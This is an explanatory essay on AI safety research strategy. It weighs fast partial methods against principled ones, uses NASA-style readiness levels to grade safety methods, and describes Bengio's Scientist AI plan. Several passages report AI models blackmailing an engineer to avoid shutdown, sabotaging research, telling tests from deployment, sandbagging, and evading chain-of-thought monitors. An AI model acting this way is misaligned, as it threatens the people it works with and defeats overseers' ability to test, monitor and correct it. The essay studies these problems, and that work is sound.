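# Rigour and speed in AI safety research: staging work by readiness and slowing frontier development

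## Why urgency forces a choice between fast and well-founded safety work

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Developers make a frontier model by training a very large neural network on text and other data, then on practice tasks and feedback. They do not write its behaviour line by line, so they cannot tell from the code what it will do in a new situation. Alignment is the work of making such a system pursue what its developers and users intend.

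Developers train and run AI models using compute, meaning chips and electricity. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) lists three uses that compete for the same chips: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer.

Safety researchers do not know when AI systems will become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, but what they should work on now depends partly on that date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers three dates by which AI might do all AI research without human help: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A technique that takes until 2031 to develop would be too late for the first date but ready years before the second.

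Developers can use a partial safety method soon to lower risk, but they have no general argument that it will keep working. A principled method comes with a theory or proof of when and why it works. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a partial method in which developers surround a model with several separate checks, called bumpers, and go back and try again when a check catches misbehaviour. The author expects that about half a dozen bumpers could stop any model of the relevant ability from getting past all of them, but concedes that the approach "largely gives up on the ability to make highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". A developer that keeps retraining until a model passes the tests may also select one that passes for the wrong reasons. The author accepts these drawbacks because capabilities are advancing fast and nothing better looks likely to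 be ready in time.

### What rigour means for a safety claim

In AI research generally, "rigour" mostly means sound method. *Rigor in AI* (2025) describes the usual criteria as correct use of mathematical and statistical tools, testing on large benchmarks, and comparison with enough competing systems. Safety claims need a more specific standard. When someone claims that a model will not do catastrophic harm, including in situations nobody has tried, rigour depends on how far the evidence applies to those situations.

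Behavioural tests reveal the least about a model. Evaluators put the model in a situation, such as one where lying would help it finish a task, and record what it does. These tests can begin as soon as a model exists, and they supply much of the public evidence about frontier models. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural evidence cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. It reviews reports from outside evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. These reports describe what models did under test conditions, and typically lack independently reproducible evidence about the models' internals.

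Test results carry over to real use only if the model behaves in tests as it would in deployment, and that assumption is getting weaker. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Running more tests does little about this if the model recognises all of them as tests.

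Evidence about a model's internals can go further. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside the network produce which outputs. If they could find the mechanism by which a model recognises that it is being tested, they could switch it off and see what the model does then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies, from limited to very high. It would have auditors use access to model internals to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Measurements of internals can still mislead. For example, an interpretation that fits every example so far may miss a second mechanism that does the same job.

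The highest grade is a mathematical proof, under stated assumptions, that a system of a given description cannot produce a given outcome. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, limits any formal guarantee to the conditions its proof assumes about the system's state, its dynamics, the uncertainty, the constraints and outside disturbances. For example, a proof might show that a warehouse robot never hits anyone, provided its position sensor is off by at most two centimetres. If dust pushes the error to ten centimetres, the proof no longer applies. The guarantee therefore depends on how well someone checks the sensor by ordinary measurement.

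The order of the grades is rough, because a proof from assumptions that fail in practice is worth less than a careful test in realistic conditions. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) offers a hierarchy of evidence for verifying AI systems of all kinds. It puts formal modelling and interpretable representations on the same level, since both let people reason about a system's internal logic. For catastrophic risks it makes sense to separate them, because a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, while an interpretation covers only the cases someone has checked.

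Moving up the grades usually takes time. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI's capabilities have already outpaced scientific understanding of it, and a mature science of AI would make systems far more predictable and explainable than they are now.

### Parallel work and serial time

Whether a much larger workforce could close that gap quickly depends on how the work can be divided. Some research is parallel, meaning that many people can do different parts of it at once. Other research needs serial time because each step depends on the one before, so extra workers do not make it finish sooner.

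Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses a robot factory to illustrate the limits of working in parallel. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not double in the next ten minutes, because someone has to identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, finds two limits that remain even when AI systems carry out AI research themselves. First, parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't speed up any one of them. Second, researchers, human or artificial, have to coordinate. A million of them help only insofar as they come up with different plans and learn from each other's results.

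The same reasoning applies to safety research. Testing a model across thousands of scenarios is almost fully parallel, since twice as many testers can cover twice as many scenarios. Building a theory of how goals form inside a neural network looks much more serial, because researchers often need the right concept before they can state the next question. Principled methods tend to depend on serial work.

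Nobody knows how many serial years safety research needs. Trammell accepts that faster chips would shorten each series of experiments and that AI researchers may improve in judgement as well as in number. He also thinks a shortage of research inputs has typically held technology back more than difficulty in dividing up the work, and says the relevant quantity has barely been studied. Still, a serial project has to start early, because a late surge of money or automated researchers can't rescue it as it could a parallel one.

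### An illustrative example: two projects and two possible deadlines

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a research field can pursue either a quick project, which takes 1 year and removes 30% of the risk of catastrophe, or a principled project, which takes 4 years and removes 80%. The danger is equally likely to arrive after 2 years or after 6, and a project helps only if it is complete by then.

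The field can also split its effort. Two thirds of the staff work on the quick project, which takes 1.5 years, and then join the rest on the principled one, which takes 5 years in total. The principled project alone leaves 20% of the risk, and the quick one alone leaves 70%. Their effects are independent, so together they leave 14% of the risk and remove 86%.

| Plan | Risk removed if danger comes at year 2 | Risk removed if danger comes at year 6 | Average | Average with a 1-year delay | Average with a 3-year delay |
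|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All effort on the quick project | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| All effort on the principled project | 0% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Split effort | 30% | 86% | 58% | 58% | 86% |

If researchers knew that danger would come at year 4, they should put everything into the principled project. They don't know, so they want something finished early and something better finished later. In some research agendas, this is a design rule called anytime preparedness. Short and long projects run together so that the best result so far is always ready for use.

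Delay helps only when it lets another project finish in time. A 1-year delay moves the possible dates to years 3 and 7, but the principled half of the split is still unfinished at year 3. A 3-year delay moves the early date to year 5, when that half finishes, and the average rises to 86%.

The split would do at least as well as either of the other plans even if the odds were not fifty-fifty, because it meets the early deadline with half a year to spare and the late one with a year to spare. The result depends on that slack. If the late danger came in year 4.5 instead of year 6, the split would miss it and remove only 30% of the risk on average, compared with 40% for the principled project alone.

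The finish dates are also all-or-nothing, so the benefits of delay come in larger jumps than they would in reality. A delay of two years and eleven months gains the split nothing, while a delay of three years gains it 28 percentage points. A delay of exactly two years would reverse the ranking, because the principled project alone would remove 80% and the split would still remove 58%. A field that could count on a delay would therefore plan differently from one that only hoped for it. The delay would also help less if work slowed during it.

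Independence is a minor assumption. If the quick project blocks only harms that the principled one would have blocked anyway, the split's average falls from 58% to 55%. The result depends more on the assumption that both dates are equally dangerous. If an early arrival carries twice the risk of a late one, because the world has had less time to prepare, the principled project alone removes about 27% of the total risk, less than the quick project's 30%, and the split removes about 49%.

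### Which timelines to plan for

"Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability, and people in the field disagree about whether to concentrate on the short ones. A Forethought note distinguishes how likely each date is from how much good a given effort does if that date proves right, which people in this debate tend to conflate. The note calls the second quantity "leverage".

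Several arguments support giving short timelines priority. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each person's work matters more. Researchers can also predict the systems of two years from now better than those of fifteen years from now. And someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may think most of the danger lies in futures where AI arrives unusually early.

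The argument for deferring long-term work is good for work that can be done in parallel but poor for work that must be done serially. It holds that the urgent work has to happen now if danger is near, and that people can do the long-term work later if danger is far off. Suppose the researchers in the example finish the quick project, wait to see whether year 2 passes safely, and only then start the principled project. They finish in year 6, the date of the late danger, with no room for even a month's delay.

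Longer timelines, by contrast, give people time to accumulate money, colleagues and understanding. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied many AI safety researchers and funders, at 10 to 25% a year. Pessimists about alignment have another reason to plan for later dates, because if a rushed effort would almost certainly fail, effort makes a difference mainly in futures that leave time for a proper one. People may therefore plan for short timelines if they think the risk is low and long ones if they think it is very high.

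Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. How good that future is likely to be may depend on the date, which most of this debate leaves out. A Forethought note gives two estimates, one from each author, that multiply four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe strikes, that people with good enough values hold influence, and that society then reasons and bargains its way to a good outcome. One estimate is 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. The other is 0.044 and 0.068. The estimates are far apart, but their ratios of 2035 to 2027 are closer, at about 1.3 and 1.5. On these numbers, a person who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should plan for 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

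Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet that bar, because talent would be the scarce resource on a short timeline. Funders probably do not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. Overall, Forethought thinks work against takeover has the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with direct work at the shorter end and funding at the longer end.

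These estimates are not very reliable. The authors describe several of their inputs as guesses and say that the same exercise on a different day could have given the opposite result. The conditional advice is more reliable than the numbers because it depends on what different people have to offer. If the field followed this advice, it would spread its work across several dates, with each person specialising.

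### Safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint

Developers and governments can move the date when AI becomes dangerous, which the discussion so far has treated as outside researchers' control. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes three factors in developing advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given kind of development is. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

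In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith explains how the factors fit together. In his model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier within the range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with toxic slime on the walls. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak torch for finding it, and restraint is waiting until the slime is gone before stepping forward. A developer willing to wait can still go too far if it evaluates risk poorly.

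In these terms, both projects in the invented example are safety progress, and the delay is restraint. Behavioural tests, readings of a model's internals and proofs all contribute to risk evaluation, because a developer can use them to learn where its safety range ends.

Carlsmith's essay gives a second reason to mix fast and well-founded work, which is that nobody knows how hard alignment is, just as nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. He argues that safety work should aim to raise the chances of success across the plausible levels of difficulty, and that too much focus on making systems "provably safe" can draw effort away from less exciting methods that would have helped. He objects equally to approaches that would not help if the problem turns out to be very hard.

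A pause is a temporary stop to improving frontier capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing more broadly as intervening to delay the time at which developers reach a given level of capability, which includes both pausing and slowing progress. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, instead contrasts halting and later resuming development with choosing how fast it goes. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a prominent call for a slowdown, also writes that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

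Carlsmith warns against thinking of restraint as a single pause in which researchers solve alignment and after which the race resumes. He prefers standards that apply afresh at each new level of capability, with a realistic way of meeting them. He also thinks that demanding something like a formal proof before development resumes can be a mistake, because other dangers continue during the wait. If dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and safe superintelligence would remove that chance, then another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith expects the early years of a delay to lower it by much more than that. How many years of delay would be worthwhile depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which Gan points out nobody has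 measured.

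## Technology readiness levels applied to AI safety methods

To choose between partial and principled methods, researchers need to know roughly how far each one is from use. NASA mission planners judge this for sensors and engines with technology readiness levels, a scale on which 1 is a basic idea and 9 is a product that has worked on a real mission. The National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels* traces the scale to the 1980s, when it had seven levels, and to a 1995 white paper that extended it to nine. According to *Appendix VIII* from the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, government agencies now commonly use the scale, and some organisations have adapted the definitions to their own products.

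### NASA's nine levels

Each level has an exit criterion, meaning the evidence a technology needs to complete it. The table condenses NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

| Level | What has to exist | Evidence to complete the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research |
| 2 | A practical application, still speculative | Written description of its feasibility and benefit |
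| 3 | A proof of concept, from analysis and experiment | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | A component that works in the laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions; a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | A component that works in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions; a definition of scaling requirements |
| 6 | A prototype that works in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
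| 7 | A prototype that works in the operational environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | The finished product, qualified through tests | Test results that verify predictions |
| 9 | The finished product on an actual mission | Documented results of the mission |

A relevant environment reproduces the most important conditions of the operational environment, which is where the technology will be used. A vacuum chamber, for example, is a relevant environment for a satellite part.

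Reviewers decide whether a technology moves up a level by comparing its documented results with the exit criterion, and they give no credit for promise. NASA's guide to readiness assessment treats a level as a description of a technology's performance history, and gives examples of how different NASA centres, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assess readiness.

From level 4 to level 8, test results must be good and must also agree with what the engineers predicted. If an antenna works twice as well as its designers calculated, the calculation was wrong, and the designers would be relying on it for any conditions they cannot test on the ground.

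NASA's Earth Science Technology Office funds work at several readiness levels at once. An older edition of NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* charts the range of levels in which each of its programme areas generally invests. Early work in one area can therefore continue alongside late work in another. This is close to anytime preparedness, because a mission that needs an instrument soon can use the most mature one while a better one is still in development.

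A readiness level applies to a technology in a particular use. *Assessing Technology Readiness*, from the US agency NOAA Fisheries, puts radar at level 9 for avoiding collisions with ships but at levels 2 to 3 for avoiding collisions with whales. Researchers have used radar to detect whales in a few settings, with mixed success. Even at level 9, radar prevents a collision only if someone on the ship acts on what it shows.

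### The version for machine learning

A satellite part stays much the same after launch, but a system that learns from data can get worse when the data change, and a small repair to one component can alter how the others behave. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore adapted the scale in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021). They added a level 0 for theory, where researchers may have no data. Levels 1 and 2 cover experiments on sample or simulated data, and level 4 requires a demonstration on real data. At level 5, where many projects stall, the work passes from researchers to product teams. Engineers connect the technology to existing systems at level 7, test its final form at level 8, and release and monitor it at level 9.

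The review panel changes as the work matures. At level 0 the head of the research team is the only reviewer. Engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Reviewers either pass the technology or list what it still needs. A document called a TRL Card stays with the technology at every level and records its assumptions and known weaknesses. According to its level 4 card, one system that analysed images of brain tissue would need full retraining if the imaging equipment changed. A system with several components has the level of its least mature component.

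Unlike NASA's scale, this version has official ways to send work back to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call switchbacks. Engineers may discover a gap when they put components together and return one of them to research. A review panel may also send a component back, often because money or priorities have shifted. Other switchbacks are fixed rules, and the strictest requires anyone who changes a component of a deployed system to take it back to level 7 or lower. Any work sent back must pass the later reviews again. Lavin and colleagues criticise the traditional scale for treating progress as one-way, and argue that trying to eliminate backward steps may stifle innovation without saving much time.

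One of their cases shows how a switchback can keep slow work from holding up fast work. A team was preparing to release software that finds meteors in night-sky video when it found a promising way to learn from unlabelled footage. The team sent that feature back to level 7, for the next version, so that the rest of the project did not have to wait.

The evidence for the framework consists of cases like this one, which its developers chose and described. They did not compare these cases with matched projects that did not use the framework. The cases show that teams can use it, but not how much safer their systems became.

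### Grading safety methods

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) has applied the scale to alignment, though only briefly. Its textbook chapter *AGI Safety*, whose latest references date from 2024, judges that most of the alignment solutions it discusses have very low readiness levels. The chapter gives no numbers for individual methods, but it sets a demanding standard for solutions, which should keep working as AI becomes more capable, hold up in new situations and under attack, and cost little enough that developers will adopt them.

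That judgement can still apply to methods in products that people use every day, because, as with radar, a method can have one level for today's chatbots and another for far more capable systems. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that score well. CeSIA calls this technique and its variants fragile, and says they could not remove deception that a model had learned during training.

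Another approach is AI control, which aims to prevent a catastrophe even if the AI is trying to cause one. Developers might isolate the AI, limit what it can access, and have people or other software monitor what it does. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that using one language model to monitor another is now common. CeSIA thinks control is achievable for AI that is not wildly superhuman but probably will not scale beyond that.

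The levels in the next table are illustrative judgements based on comparing NASA's criteria with the published evidence. No agency, developer or cited author has assigned them.

| Method | Use | Illustrative level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Making chatbots helpful and polite | 9 | Routine use in products |
| Training on human feedback | Keeping a superhuman, deceptive AI safe | 2 | A speculative application, with some evidence against it |
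| AI control | Containing agents like today's | 7 | Monitors work on real agents, but researchers understand their limits poorly |
| AI control | Containing a superintelligence | 2 | A speculative application with no proof of concept |
| Theory of how to make an AI accept correction | Any advanced AI | 1 | Published ideas, no working system |

The first two methods are rated at least five levels lower for AI far beyond human ability than for today's AI. Anyone who calls a safety method "ready" therefore has to say which models it is ready for.

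### A worked example: Anthropic's training against blackmail

A safety method can work in one setting and still not be ready for another, as Anthropic found with its own models. In fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training. The great majority of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been good enough for chatbots, but not for agents that read email and act on their own.

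Their main test had three kinds of scenario, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. The team first trained it on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

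The training did not reduce misalignment in Anthropic's broader automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour in situations unlike the training examples, although the test alone suggested success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such examples and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those examples.

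In NASA's terms, the method worked in the laboratory but failed in a more relevant environment. It also made the laboratory test less useful, because a low score is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere once the model has trained on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Satellite engineers don't have this problem, since testing one antenna in a vacuum chamber doesn't make the chamber less useful for testing the next.

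Other kinds of training did carry over. The most efficient kind used conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the model has nothing to gain. With 3 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), this training did as well on the test as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it gave the best overall result on the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, about 19 times the rate with it.

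Training on both documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well also helped. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Making the exercises more varied brought a smaller gain. When the team added tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises, the model improved faster on the test, even though it never needed the tools.

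Reviewers also have to consider these steps together. A companion study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), found that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. A training step that passed review after one set of documents may therefore need another review if the documents change.

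On an illustrative grading, training on test-like cases might reach level 4. The methods that carried over might reach level 9 for reducing misbehaviour in current agents, since Anthropic has used them in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. The same methods would be at level 3 or 4 for preventing a catastrophe by a much more capable model. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the methods will keep working as models improve. They also acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

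A strict NASA reviewer might not grant even those levels, because they require results to match predictions. Kutasov and colleagues expected the constitution documents to help and gave reasons, but did not predict by how much. They call several other results surprising and say they lack a full explanation of why the methods work. Without one, they cannot calculate how the methods would perform on a model they have not tested.

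### How a method can lose readiness

A safety method can also become less ready without anyone changing it. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Another model can read this text and flag signs of planned misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommended investing in this method but warned that it might be fragile. The evidence was still encouraging in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning.

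By the end of 2026 the evidence had become much less favourable. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they do write. Models that learned to predict text better in their first stage of training were better at solving problems without written steps, and some design changes had the same effect. Later training can give models more control over what they write. Both measures are imperfect, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This matters to OpenAI because it treats the ability to monitor its models as a core part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated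 use.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, came to a similar view in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by the institute's researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had drawn on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. The institute had expected some decline, but some of the properties weakened faster than the researchers anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives one of the measurements in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

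A model's written reasoning is most useful as evidence when the model has to write it out to solve a hard problem, and better models need to do this less. Monitoring can therefore become less effective, even though the monitors did not get worse. The problem is hard to avoid because it comes partly from ordinary progress. draganover (2026) collects evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that models which predict text better can also do more without written reasoning, and calls on all frontier developers to publish how closely these two abilities are correlated in their own models.

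NASA's exit criteria do not provide for lowering a technology's level. The version by Lavin and colleagues handles this better, because a new AI model counts as a changed component and the monitoring system would have to return to level 7 or lower. In an illustrative grading, reading a model's reasoning was at level 9 for the models of early 2026, and it returns to level 7 with each more capable model until new tests support level 9 again.

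Regular measurements would show when that should happen. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. Each condition depends on the one before it, so if several indicators raise a warning at once, the earliest failed condition in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed.

Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability that models have lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its final output. The method was tested on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, and monitoring improved in all three. This is a laboratory result, at about level 4 on an illustrative grading, and the method would have to work on frontier models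 before anyone could rely on it.

Planning therefore has to account for when a partial method will stop working, as well as when it will be ready. If the quick project in the earlier invented example stopped working before year 6, the risk it removes on average would fall from 30% to 15%. The split plan's figure would fall only from 58% to 55%, because the principled project would be ready by then.

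### What the scale leaves out

A readiness level does not measure how strong the assurance is. Level 9 means that a technology has worked in use, but it does not indicate how rarely the technology fails. If a safeguard works a million times in a row, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3 in a million. That rate would allow about 3,000 failures over the next billion uses, which may be acceptable for rude answers but not for catastrophes. The calculation also assumes that future uses resemble past ones, which is doubtful when the models keep changing.

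A method that is more ready for use can give weaker assurance. Training on human feedback is in everyday use but is only a partial method. A safety proof would give much stronger assurance, but might not apply to any system built so far. A planner therefore needs grades for both readiness and assurance. The research agenda called Guaranteed Safe AI has its own graded lists for the parts of a safety proof.

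The highest levels are also hard to reach safely. To complete level 7, engineers have to test a prototype in its operational environment. NASA can recover from losing a probe in such a test. But a method meant to stop a superintelligence from seizing control would have to be tested on a superintelligence, which could seize control if the method failed. CeSIA makes a related point about improving safety through trial and error, which is that experience with current systems may mislead researchers if AI suddenly becomes unmanageable above some threshold.

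Researchers can partly test safety methods on less capable models. CeSIA suggests training an AI to escape from its restrictions and checking whether it succeeds. If it fails even then, the restrictions are probably strong enough for a model of that ability. The result would not apply to a more capable model, which is one reason some developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

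Theory fits the scale worst. A technology cannot complete NASA's level 3 without laboratory demonstrations or simulations, so a theory of how goals form in neural networks could advance for a decade and stay near the bottom. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) compares six alternatives to NASA's scale, and only the machine-learning version has a level 0 for first principles. Even on that version, theory raises a project's level only slightly. In one medical example from Lavin and colleagues, the researchers had to prove mathematically that their data could answer their question, and the proof moved the project from level 0 to level 1.

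The numbers do not measure time, either. Moving from level 1 to level 2 may take a week in one field and twenty years in another, so two projects at the same level may finish at very different times. This becomes a problem when managers use levels as targets. Lavin and colleagues recommend measuring a team's progress by the levels it reaches in a given period, which makes sense for a product team. A safety laboratory that did the same would reward work that quickly produces a prototype, and its theorists, whose work tends to need serial time, could appear to make no progress for years.

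## Scientist AI and Google DeepMind's plan: two agendas built to be usable at any time

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call their plan to run short and long projects together "anytime preparedness". They want to build Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict events without having goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads the work and in June 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to carry it out.

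In the short term, Bengio and colleagues want to turn an existing model into a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the harm of an AI's answer or action and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. In the long term, they want to train a new kind of AI from scratch. They accept that the early steps offer weaker assurance than the long-term design, but think those steps may be all that anyone has when AI agents become powerful enough for people to lose control of them.

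Two months later, Google DeepMind published a safety plan that also uses the word "anytime", but in a different sense. Its researchers mainly choose methods that developers could add to current models at short notice and leave slower research outside the main plan.

### The short-term guardrail

Developers would build the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, or training it further, on the narrower task of generating hypotheses that explain what a proposed action would do. Bengio and colleagues plan to reuse generative flow networks, a technique for training a model to produce many different candidates in proportion to their scores, instead of only the best one. The variety matters because the dangerous explanation of an action may not be the most likely one.

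The model also has to learn to turn ordinary text into separate statements that are each true or false. A language model assigns probabilities to words, so it estimates how likely someone is to write "this file is safe to delete", which is different from how likely the statement is to be true.

When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail lists the plausible interpretations of the relevant safety rule and estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them. If that probability is above the threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. The agent's operators might then fall back on a simpler AI with narrower powers, or ask a person to decide.

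Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office agent tries to delete a folder. The guardrail estimates a 90% chance that the folder is a duplicate, in which case deleting it has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. There is a 10% chance that the folder holds the only copy of the payroll records, in which case the chance of harm is 60%. The overall chance of harm is about 6%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the deletion. A guardrail that used only the most likely explanation would estimate a 0.1% chance of harm and allow the deletion.

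The plan also calls for upper bounds on harm, because the estimates may be wrong. If the chance that the folder is the only copy could be as high as 20%, the upper bound on harm is about 12%, and a cautious developer would compare that figure with the threshold.

A question that assumes something impossible has no reliable answer. A conditional probability is a fraction, and if its premise has zero probability, the fraction is zero divided by zero and any answer fits. Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail reject questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises, since a capable AI might exploit them as loopholes.

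The weak point is the model inside the guardrail. It learned from human writing and probably from rewards, like the agents it is supposed to check, so it may share their faults. Bengio and colleagues say such guardrails are not perfectly reliable, and that more research is needed on whether even their long-term system could guarantee safety when a powerful agent hides its goals.

### The long-term design

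The long-term system has two parts. A world model generates theories of what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Developers would train the inference machine from scratch, partly on synthetic examples from the world model.

Both parts are designed to estimate the Bayesian posterior. The system starts by assigning each theory a prior probability, giving simpler theories higher probabilities. It then raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers the rest. The result is the posterior. To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Computing this exactly is usually impossible, so a neural network approximates it. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more compute, which would make the system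 more accurate and safer.

Bengio proposes starting again because current training can give models goals that nobody chose. His paper *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) traces these goals to two sources. Models first learn to imitate text by people pursuing their own goals. They then learn by trial and error to do whatever earns rewards, including the approval of human raters, who can be flattered or deceived. After training, models continue to behave as if the rewards were still coming.

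Bengio and colleagues want to remove both sources, and they add several other protections:

- The training data are fixed, so the system cannot improve its score by changing the world.
- Each consistent question has one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a plan over time.
- Users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. A prediction that a bank will fail, for example, could cause customers to withdraw their money and make the bank fail.

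Bengio and colleagues also argue that the prior makes theories with hidden goals less likely. A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, so 10 bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. This argument depends on goals being an addition to a theory that would predict just as well without them. It is weaker if something like goal-seeking turns out to be a compact way to make good predictions. They say this threat needs more research.

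### The 2026 safety case

In July 2026 the team published a formal argument for part of this design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers the Predictor, a component that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Ordinary, checkable software surrounds the Predictor and determines which answers are released. This software includes a guardrail that uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm.

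Before training, developers would label the data so that the Predictor can tell facts from claims. If a company states on its website that a chemical is harmless, they would record this as "the company claimed that the chemical is harmless". The Predictor must treat the truth of the claim as one possible reason the company made it, alongside others such as the company's wish to sell the chemical. A single fact can explain many laboratory results and news reports, so Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn facts as the simplest explanation of what people write. They set requirements for this labelling but have no finished method for it.

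#### Consequence invariance

The central condition is consequence invariance. Developers must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens, or what they expect to happen, when people use its answers. This includes comparing several saved versions after release and keeping the one that had the best results. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers. Later events can enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

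Formally, suppose we swap possible futures that are equally likely under the prior and leave the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if the swap doesn't change how it treats a Predictor altered to match.

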